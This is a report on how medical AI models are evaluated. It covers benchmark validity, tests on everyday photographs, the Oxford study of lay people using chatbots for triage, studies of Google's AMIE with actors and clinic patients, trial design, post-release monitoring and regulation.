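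MedHELM also shows that a model's general reputation can be a poor guide to its medical performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash stood at the 86th percentile in general rankings but at the 44th in the medical one. How models compare also depends on how their results are summarized. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini had the same average score, 0.71, but Gemini won 43% of its head-to-head comparisons and GPT-4o mini won 37%. MedHELM's greater breadth makes weaknesses easier to detect, although 15 of its 22 subcategories rest on a single benchmark. Its tasks still use separate datasets, so it can't supply the joint rate either.

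Another remedy is to replace examination questions with material from patient care. BRIDGE, a benchmark from Mass General Brigham, covers 87 tasks in nine languages, and its developers used it to evaluate 95 models, according to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models score about 92 on medical examinations but at most 44.8% on BRIDGE. Some of the gap arises because BRIDGE tests different work, from triage to billing, so the two scores are not directly comparable measures of medical knowledge.

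A more direct approach, from research on construct validity, is to check whether marks on a test predict performance on the work it stands for. Alaa and colleagues compared seven models, now old, on MedQA and on matched hospital notes. PMY MedLlama ranked first on the examination and tied for fourth on the notes, while Llama 3 ranked sixth on the examination and first on the notes. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero across all seven models. With so few models the estimate is rough, but on this evidence a hospital couldn't have used the examination to pick the model that would do best on its own records.

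Psychologists call this kind of check criterion validity. They also check content validity, which is whether a test covers everything it claims to measure. MedQA does poorly on this too, because it has too many questions about diagnosis relative to treatment, and its tidy case histories contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses how to measure validity for language models in general.

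The same two checks would work for a whole battery. An evaluator could ask clinicians whether the parts cover everything a consultation requires, including the request for a better photograph. The evaluator could then run several models through both the battery and a set of complete cases, and see whether the models' marks on the battery predict their results on the cases. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals make such comparisons on their own records and publish only the validation scores, which would avoid sharing patient data.

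### Why separate tests are still worth running

Developers can use separate tests to locate a model's faults and to measure what each component contributes. When Yuan and colleagues switched off ClinFusion's component for processing three-dimensional scans, the model's average score on questions about such scans fell from 65.8 to 62.8, and its average for written reports fell from 15.7 to 11.7.

Separate tests are also easier to repeat. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark and check someone else's score. Measuring the model's effect on care usually requires building it into a health system, which Alaa and colleagues point out is impossible for most researchers. Alaa and colleagues add that simulated consultations are constructed tests too, so their validity would still need checking if they replaced benchmarks.

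Separate tests can be used to rule models out, because the joint rate can't exceed the lowest mark. A model that reads 40% of images correctly will get everything right for at most 40% of similar patients, regardless of its knowledge and writing. If the low mark reflects a real lack of ability, it is enough to reject the model for work that depends on reading images. A dental service that needed reliable X-ray readings could have rejected GPT-4o on its 43.31% alone, without paying a dentist to mark its conversations.

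## What changes when real people take the photographs and ask the questions?

A patient who consults a model has to take the photograph, decide which facts to type and work out what the reply means for her. In tests, the developers normally handle these steps. A model that does well on a prepared version of her case can still fail to help her if any of them goes wrong.

### Photographs from outside the clinic

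Most tests of image reading use pictures that trained staff made with specialized equipment. *ReXInTheWild* (Banerjee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary photographs. The researchers sampled 32,982 pictures from medical journal articles and had GPT-5 pick out those that showed people or body parts in everyday settings, which were fewer than 5%. GPT-5 then wrote questions with three to five options. Two automatic editing steps removed wording that gave away the answer. They also made the wrong options more tempting, for example by offering "the image is normal" when an abnormality was subtle. Clinicians checked 1,086 questions in two rounds, rewriting 310 and deleting 131, which left 955 questions about 484 photographs.

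| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Weakest large topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 75–81% | Head and neck (74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 69–75% | Eyes (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 65–71% | Eyes (59%) |
| MedGemma-4B | 37% | 34–40% | Head and neck (31%) |

Guessing would score between 20% and 33%, depending on the number of options, so MedGemma did only a little better than chance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that models may need a lot of exposure to everyday photographs, not just medical images. But MedGemma-4B is also small, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its size from that of its training.

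Photographs from home are harder to interpret than clinical images. A radiographer positions every patient in much the same way, and a clinic photographer can control light and distance, but a patient may have only a phone and a bathroom lamp. Overexposure can wash out fine detail, and an odd angle can change the apparent shape of a body part. In one example from *ReXInTheWild*, technical flaws obscure abnormal eyelashes on a lower lid.

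Framing can also remove information. A mole at least 7 mm across scores a point on the NICE checklist, but its size can't be judged from a close-up unless something of known size is in the picture. The close-up also leaves out the rest of the woman's skin, where a doctor could check whether her other moles look similar.

An experienced clinician sorted 50 errors from each of the three best models into four types. An error could belong to more than one.

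| Type of error | Example | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Confusing left and right, or a bent and a straight joint | 28% | 34% | 28% |
| Location | Missing that a person's feet are on the ground | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| Description | Getting a colour, shape or texture wrong | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| Cause and effect | Misjudging how a pose affects the muscles | 16% | 18% | 10% |

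These are shares of each model's errors, not of all its answers. Gemini had a larger share of geometry errors than GPT-5 but made fewer errors overall, so geometry errors affected about 7% of its answers and 9% of GPT-5's. With only 50 errors per model, the differences between models could easily be due to chance, but basic mistakes were common in all three. A model that confuses a bent knee with a straight one can give bad exercise advice even if its anatomical knowledge is good.

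The photographs still differ from those that patients send. Journals tend to publish rare and severe cases, and some of the pictures had labels or redactions. The clinicians also deleted questions when the photograph was unsuitable, so the test doesn't measure how a model responds to an unusable photograph. Banerjee and colleagues left most skin questions to existing tests, so this one covers little of what the woman with the mole needs. They also report no test with the images removed, so some of the accuracy may come from the wording of the questions and options.

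*MedLesionVQA*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tests models and doctors on visible conditions of the body surface. It contains about 12,000 previously unpublished images from more than 10,000 patient visits. The best of more than 20 models answered 56.2% of questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for primary physicians and 73.2% for senior specialists. Even the senior specialists missed more than a quarter of the questions, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can settle such cases from pictures alone.

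None of these figures measures how much less accurate models are on photographs taken at home. Jiang and colleagues found lower accuracy on hospital cases than on public collections, but the hospital cases were also more severe. A cleaner experiment would be to photograph the same mole in a clinic and at home, then ask the same question about both pictures.

### Results for different groups of patients

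An average can also hide poor results for some patients. Answering the question about the mole's colour means comparing it with the surrounding skin, so the contrast depends partly on the woman's skin tone. Banerjee and colleagues report accuracy by topic but not by skin tone. Reporting it by skin tone as well would take a larger test. If 5% of their photographs showed dark skin, about 48 questions would concern those patients, and an accuracy of 70% on them would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

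Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had enough images in *FMBench* to compare groups, but these were retinal photographs from an eye hospital rather than patients' own pictures. They generated 30,000 questions from 10,000 images and the accompanying reports, and recorded each patient's race, gender, ethnicity and language. All eight open models they tested performed unevenly across groups. These models are now old, and some questions were about treatment, which a retinal photograph can't show. The result is a reason to check newer models, but it can't be used to estimate how unequal they are.

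Wu and colleagues also propose a single score that rewards both accuracy and equal treatment:

fairness-aware performance = weighted average score − λ × weighted standard deviation between groups

The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how heavily inequality counts. Suppose λ is 1 and a model scores 0.70 for 95% of patients and 0.30 for the other 5%. If the weights follow group size, the average is 0.68, the standard deviation is 0.09 and the final score is 0.59. If the disadvantaged group made up half of the patients, the same gap would give a final score of 0.30. Failing a small minority therefore lowers the score fairly little, and a buyer would learn more from the separate group scores.

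### The Oxford experiment

The woman also has to describe her problem. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and a team based largely at Oxford tested how well members of the public do this with a chatbot in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each person up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Each scenario included symptoms, medical history and details of daily life, some of them irrelevant.

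Participants imagined themselves as the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS site. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

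| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

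The control group, who had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one. If a third of chatbot users had succeeded, that ratio would correspond to about 47% of the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, and only 43% of choices across the whole study were right. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

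The models alone identified conditions correctly 94.9% of the time on average, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy occurred once people were involved. But the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average. Even if every participant had described the scenario perfectly and followed the model's advice, more than four in ten would still have chosen the wrong level.

### Where the information was lost

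On average, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, so the rate had already fallen by about 26 percentage points before participants decided whether to accept a suggestion. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later.

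The models also misread some messages. Twice, a model focused on a minor detail, such as "Saudi Arabia", instead of considering the whole case. In another two conversations, a model first answered correctly, then made new, wrong suggestions after the participant added details. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

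At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions. A clinician marking the transcript might credit the model for mentioning the right condition even if the participant didn't include it in their answer.

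*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful comparison because participants couldn't leave out any details. In March 2024, 600 adults in Germany read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw either ChatGPT's reply to the full description or the result from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

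Complete information was evidently not enough to make ChatGPT's reply useful. The trial can't show whether the advice was wrong or readers drew the wrong conclusion from it. In separate interviews with 24 people, some said too much information overwhelmed them, and some criticized generic replies. The trial also can't show how well people use Ada themselves, because the researchers entered the symptoms for them.

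Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted their results. The models' accuracy on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the examination questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

Simulated patients were not much better as a guide. The researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act like a patient without medical knowledge. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found easy. Better simulators may exist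 by now, but this result weakens any claim about real patients that rests on simulated ones, including those in the radiology conversations of Yao and colleagues.

The Oxford experiment used only text, and its participants were not ill. A sick person might describe her own symptoms more carefully, or be too frightened to. A photograph could help by showing details that the sender wouldn't think to type. For example, a woman might not mention a black patch on her mole, but the photograph could show it. A photograph could also mislead the model if the lighting hides the patch. An experiment with written scenarios can't show which effect would be larger.

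### Do newer models help?

Participants in the Oxford study used the models between August and October 2024, so the study's percentages don't describe current models. A larger trial used somewhat newer ones. According to its registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, researchers in Wuhan planned to enrol 6,360 adults in China and assign them to use either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration gives no results.

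Its design improves on the Oxford study by having every participant answer first without help, which lets the researchers measure how much each person gains. However, they excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes and search users who finished in under three. This could favour the chatbot group by removing more of its hasty participants.

Tests without human users suggest that newer models still don't reliably ask for what people leave out. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) describe a July 2026 test of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four cases that open with short, misspelled messages. One patient blames food poisoning for their vomiting and reveals only later that they take insulin and have skipped a dose, which can be life-threatening. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice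 before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models asked about long-term illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case.

The models did better once the danger was explicit. They corrected an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help, in 8 of 9 cases. When the message was "chest hurt", they began with warning signs rather than home care. Hua and colleagues found the weakness mainly when the first message sounded harmless. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the patients were scripts or language models.

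Examination-style instructions can also make models look worse than they are. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended slower care than necessary in 51.6% of emergency scenarios. Advisory Board (2026) reports that OpenAI said the test didn't reflect typical use and that the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports that objection. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 63.6% with examination-style instructions and 70.1% when the same kinds of cases were written as ordinary patient messages. But researchers wrote those messages too, so the advantage could shrink or disappear if real patients omit more.

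### What readers understand about a scan

Lay readers prefer simplified radiology reports to the originals. In one comparison of fictional German reports, more than 20 lay readers rated the originals very low for understandability, but rated versions simplified by GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B above four out of five on average. Radiologists found errors that could harm a patient in the Llama and Mixtral versions but none in the GPT-4o versions, even though the lay readers had rated all three models about equally.

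The plain-language captions of Jang and colleagues had a similar problem. Students gave them higher marks for being understandable than radiologists gave them for being correct. In both cases, readers rated a text without having to answer questions about what it said, so the ratings measure how well people felt they understood it.

A comprehension test measures what readers understand from a model's explanation. For example, an invented CT report might describe a small, probably harmless lump in the lung and recommend another scan in a year. An evaluator would let one group read the model's explanation, take it away, and ask what the scan found, whether it ruled out cancer and what should happen next. Another group would answer the same questions after reading the original report, to show how much the explanation adds.

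The answer key has to come from the original report. If the report calls a lump "probably harmless" but the explanation calls it "harmless", a reader who understands the explanation perfectly will believe that the scan has ruled out cancer. A key written from the explanation would mark this belief as correct. The reader would probably also rate the explanation highly, because "harmless" is clearer.

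Clinicians' marks can't replace readers' answers either. Suppose an explanation correctly conveys 90% of the facts a patient needs, and readers take in 70% of those. They learn 63% of what they need, but a radiologist who marks only the text would give it 90%. The Oxford results suggest that the loss between text and reader can be large, at least for symptoms. A relevant condition appeared in about two thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of people's answers.

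### Better models or better interfaces?

A more knowledgeable model would help most with tasks that the models did badly on their own, which in the Oxford study meant choosing the level of care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models working alone chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. A more knowledgeable model would also help with photographs, since no interface can make a model detect a second colour that it misses in a sharp picture.

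More knowledge would do little to close the other gap. The models in the Oxford study named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, so a perfect score would have added only about five percentage points. The larger losses came from incomplete descriptions and from how people used the replies. A newer model could reduce those losses too if it asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation, but knowledge examinations don't test whether a model will do this.

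Hua and colleagues changed some of that behaviour with a short instruction to ask about urgency first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and summarize the case for a clinician. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, and 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary. But the instruction changed the timing of the models' questions more than it improved their choice of questions, and only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case.

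Developers can control the questions more tightly. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot found the right chart among its top three choices in 95.29% of tests and followed the charts correctly in 99.10%. However, the conversations were synthetic, and a flowchart can misdirect someone who misunderstands a question.

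People seem willing to answer questions before they get advice. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies with 163 people who asked about their own health. Participants valued a chatbot that asked for more context, even when this delayed its answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, they rated a version built to ask for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings, like those of simplified reports, don't measure whether people made better decisions.

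An app could reject a blurred picture, ask for a coin beside the mole and request a second photograph from further away. At the end of the conversation, it could ask the woman when she plans to see a doctor, and correct her if she answers "after my trip". These steps address the losses more directly than raising the model's examination score by a few points would, but they also give her more chances to give up.

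The trial of Ada and ChatGPT is the best evidence here that the choice of tool can improve people's decisions, but the two tools differed in both their advice and their presentation. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to an older or a newer model, and to an ordinary chat window or one that guides them through the photograph and the questions. If the newer model helped only in the guided version, developers would need to improve the model and the chat window together.

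## What evidence beyond test items bears on patient-facing use?

Researchers can run four kinds of study between test items and general use. They can hire actors to play patients, let real patients use a model while clinicians watch, compare patients who have the model with patients who don't, and monitor the model after release.

| Step | What it can reveal that earlier steps can't | What it leaves open |
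|---|---|---|
| Consultations with actors | Whether the model asks people for missing facts and photographs, and what they think of the conversation | How people behave when they are ill |
| Supervised use in a clinic | How the model copes with real complaints, and whether its diagnoses match what doctors later find | Whether patients do better than they would without it |
| Comparative trial | Whether the model changes patients' decisions or health | Harms too rare to appear in the trial |
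| Monitoring after release | Rare harms, unexpected uses and the effects of updates | What would have happened without the model |

Some studies combine features of several steps. The Oxford experiment, for example, had a control group, but its participants only imagined being ill. Tests in which a language model plays the patient come before all four steps, because no person takes part in the conversations.

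### Actors who send photographs

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a research system that questions patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that also accepts images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026.

This version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, inside a program that divides the consultation into phases. While taking the history, AMIE keeps a profile of the patient and lists of possible diagnoses and missing information. It uses these to choose its next question, and it asks for a photograph when the symptoms warrant one. If the picture is unclear, it can ask for better light or another angle. Once it has enough information, it presents the likely diagnoses and a plan, then answers the patient's questions.

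The study used 105 scenarios built around phone photographs of skin, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and clinical documents such as laboratory reports. The skin photographs came from a collection contributed by internet users. Saab and colleagues chose skin and ECG images that experts had found ambiguous, and had specialists check that neither the image nor the history was enough for a confident diagnosis. In half of the ECG and document scenarios, the image was a phone photograph of a computer screen, to imitate what patients send.

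An actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 19 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three specialists then rated each of the 210 consultations. The actors could upload pictures when asked, so the study also tested whether the doctor or model would ask for one, which image questions do not test.

AMIE had the right diagnosis among its first three in 80% of scenarios, compared with 68% for the physicians, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in the same journal. Specialists rated AMIE higher on seven of nine measures of how it handled images and documents. It also did better on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy and communication.

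AMIE was significantly more accurate than the physicians on scenarios with documents, but not on those with skin photographs or ECGs. It also didn't differ significantly from them in how often it reported findings that weren't in the image. Saab and colleagues found no measure on which the physicians did significantly better. But the 105 scenarios averaged only 35 per type of image, so the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction. It therefore doesn't show whether AMIE or a physician would more accurately diagnose the photograph from the woman with the mole.

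AMIE's results also varied a lot between types of image. In separate tests with a language model playing the patient, AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first in 98% of document cases but only 28% of ECG cases.

The comparison with physicians has other weaknesses. Doctors rarely diagnose by typing, and these physicians couldn't examine patients or hear their tone of voice. The specialists may have recognized AMIE by its style. The scenario writers made up histories to fit existing pictures, so the person in a photograph may never have had the symptoms the actor described. Google's own employees ran the study, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that AMIE isn't open source, which prevents independent testing.

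Tests with patient actors can also reveal abilities that image questions miss. In the simulated cases, AMIE, which could question the patient as well as view the images, diagnosed more accurately than the base model did from the images alone. Part of the gain may have come from AMIE's extra program, but a model that does badly on isolated photographs may still do reasonably well if it can ask how long a mole has been changing.

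*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) extends the method over several visits, comparing AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Specialists judged 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit appropriate, against 72% of the physicians' plans. Such a study can show whether a model revises a treatment that isn't working, though the actors' recovery or decline is still scripted.

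### Real patients, with a physician watching

In 2025, a later version of AMIE took histories from patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited adults who had booked an urgent care appointment. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the complaint and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who was meant to read the transcript and a summary beforehand. One hundred people completed the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who also went to their appointment.

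Patients in the clinic study could chat with AMIE only by text, so the study provides no evidence about how AMIE handles a patient's own photograph. The multimodal study included photographs but no real patients. The two studies also used different base models, so their results can't simply be combined.

A physician watched every chat on a shared screen and could stop it if the patient asked, if the chat caused serious distress, or if there was a risk of clinical harm or of the patient harming themselves or others. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped. Physicians spoke to patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

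A serious problem could exist even if none of 100 chats had to be stopped. If 3% of chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A failure that affected one chat in 1,000 would not appear in about 90% of 100-chat tests. Millions of people use chatbots for health questions, so even a failure that rare could harm many people.

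The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and anyone booked for a mental health complaint. No participant turned out to need emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognized such a patient. Participants needed a computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

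Even so, testing in a clinic revealed things that scripted patients couldn't. Two people had booked for one complaint but wanted to discuss another, which was related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Both had to leave the study, but a public chatbot would have to handle such patients. Patients also trusted AMIE less than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of concerns more highly than the patients did, which is a reason not to rely on clinicians' ratings of how a conversation feels to a patient.

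Eight weeks after each clinic appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions determined the final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, first in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. But in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Some of these diagnoses came from a clinic doctor who had read AMIE's list and may have been influenced by it, which would make AMIE look more accurate than it was.

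Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors without knowing whose they were. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinic's doctors had the advantage of examining the patients and reading both their records and AMIE's transcripts. Neither the patients nor the clinic's doctors saw AMIE's plans, so the ratings don't show how following those plans would affect patients.

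An answer key would usually miss differences in cost and practicality. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that tests should assess reasoning, process safety and resource use as well as the final answer.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better because of AMIE. It tested AMIE together with a watching physician, a conversation afterwards to correct errors, and an appointment within days. Brodeur and colleagues describe a different safeguard at a French health company, where a physician must rate every reply from the chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole at home has no such protection, and good results under supervision don't show that the supervision is unnecessary.

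### Comparing patients with and without the model

Researchers can find out whether a model helps patients by randomly assigning some to use it and others to seek help as they normally would. If the patients have a changing mole, researchers could measure how many in each group see a doctor within two weeks. If 60% normally do so and the model raises that to 70%, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

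Trials must be much larger to detect rare harms. If delays seriously harmed 1% of patients under usual care and the chatbot doubled that to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients per group for the same chance of detecting the increase. Researchers can make trials less expensive by measuring appointments instead of cancers, but they must then assume that earlier appointments lead to better health. They would also need to count unnecessary appointments, since a chatbot that sent everyone to a doctor would do very well on this measure.

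A trial also has to test people and the model together, as they will work in practice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, and the trial used only six written cases, but the doctors gained very little from a model that outscored them. A clinician who checks a model's advice may therefore reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

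Few trials of this kind exist for generative models. Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* contrasts the many randomized trials of AI for medical images with the lack of evidence for generative AI. Those earlier systems usually do one narrow task, such as flagging a suspicious scan for a radiologist, so their trial results can't be applied to a chatbot that advises patients. A 2026 *Nature Medicine* editorial, quoted in Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, likewise warns that evidence of value for patients, providers or health systems "remains scarce".

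### How rare such evidence is in eye care

These studies are rare even in eye care, where images are central to diagnosis. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, reviewed 187 studies published up to November 2024.

| Feature | Studies out of 187 |
|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 176 |
| Compared the model with eye doctors | 63 |
| Used real patients' data | 45 |
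| Included images | 19 |
| Measured calibration or uncertainty | 5 |
| Used the model in real clinical practice | 4 |

None of the four studies in clinical practice was a randomized trial. The low number for calibration is also a problem for patients. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the diagnoses it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Of two equally accurate models, the one that expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong gives a patient a reason to get a second opinion.

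Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 evaluations of diagnosis and found an average accuracy of 59%, but the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to accuracy in almost any particular situation. GPT-3.5 scored higher than its successor, GPT-4, probably because one study of 422 unusually difficult cases tested GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5.

A second review suggests that little had changed by early 2025. *How Far Have Large Language Models Advanced in Ophthalmology?* (Kim, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used different criteria and included 91 studies published up to April 2025. About 10% had checked a model against past clinical data, and two had piloted one with new patients. Both reviews miss more recent work, so their counts can't show how many studies exist at the end of 2026.

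Zhang and colleagues propose closing the gap in stages. Developers would first test a model on a shared benchmark, which they could rerun after every update, and then on past patient records. Next, they would run it silently in a clinic, with only researchers seeing its output, before letting clinicians use it. Those clinicians could overrule it. The last stage would be a full randomized trial. The silent stage would suit a service that assesses skin photographs. The model could write a reply to each new photograph while a dermatologist handled the case as usual, and researchers could count dangerous replies before any patient read one.

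Testing models on past cases can also reveal dangers that examination scores don't show. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a test called NOHARM, which uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. The 31 models tested gave responses with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on existing benchmarks.

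There is still no agreed way to test these systems. *Medical AI has a measurement problem* (Nature, July 2026) uses the development of two medical AI assistants to raise the question of how best to evaluate what works while the technology is changing so fast.

### After release

After general release, a model reaches more people than any trial can recruit, including people whom researchers would have excluded. Monitoring can then detect problems that affect only one user in 10,000. Complaints are not enough, because a user whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a mole has no reason to complain until much later. A developer could contact a sample of users after a few weeks or, with their consent, link their conversations to later diagnoses.

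Monitoring is also necessary because models change. Halfway through the clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the study's overall results combine data from both models. When a developer replaces the model behind a health app, earlier trial results may no longer apply. Repeating a trial for each update would take too long, so developers would have to check for new faults with separate tests.

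Monitoring can't easily show whether the model caused a bad outcome. If users of a mole-checking app have more melanomas than other people, the app may be missing cancers, or people with suspicious moles may be more likely to download it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a comparison group.

### Intended use and what regulators require

A medical product's intended use is what its maker says it is for, including who will use it, on which patients and in what setting. This use determines which test results are relevant. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* quotes the researcher Deborah Raji, who argues that current benchmarks don't reflect the applications people hope to build. The same model could have several intended uses, each needing different evidence.

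| Intended use | Most relevant evidence | Less relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a finished radiology report to a patient | Comprehension tests with real readers, checked against the report | Scores for reading scans without a report |
| Take a history before a booked appointment | The Boston clinic study | Marks on multiple-choice examinations |
| Tell a patient whether a photographed mole needs a doctor | Tests on photographs taken at home, and trials that record what patients do next | The Boston clinic study, which had no images |

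Regulators also start from intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer it from a company's advertising and other statements as well as from the label, so a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't necessarily determine the intended use. A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules, but only if it is for health professionals and doesn't analyse medical images. An app that tells patients whether a photographed mole is suspicious meets neither condition. The evidence the FDA requires for a device depends on the device's risk. The agency can also approve a plan for future updates, so that the developer doesn't need a new review for each one.

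In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to support a device's stated purpose with clinical evidence and to keep collecting data after sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs review by an outside body, and the requirements are stricter when a wrong decision could cause more harm. The EU's AI Act will add duties on risk management and human oversight for such devices, but these don't apply yet.

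In Britain, the rules that apply to a device also depend on its stated purpose. In its guidance, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency asks software developers to specify what the product does, who will use it, for which patients and where. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

These rules fit general-purpose chatbots poorly. Many people may use a chatbot as a medical product even if the company doesn't market it as one. Zhang and colleagues note that existing device rules don't clearly cover general-purpose models that developers keep updating. A patient may therefore consult a model that has had less regulatory scrutiny than a specialized app with far fewer users.

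The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models recommends that independent auditors assess these models after large-scale release and publish the results broken down by user characteristics such as age, race or disability. The guidance is not binding.

### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should describe so that others can judge or repeat a study. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models in healthcare. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), published in 2025, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its 12 main items cover matters such as the model and version, the wording and date of the questions, and how the researchers judged the answers.

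Zhang and colleagues found that most eye-care papers name only a model's main version, although developers may release several updates under the same name. Without the exact version, another team can't tell whether a different result comes from an update or a mistake.

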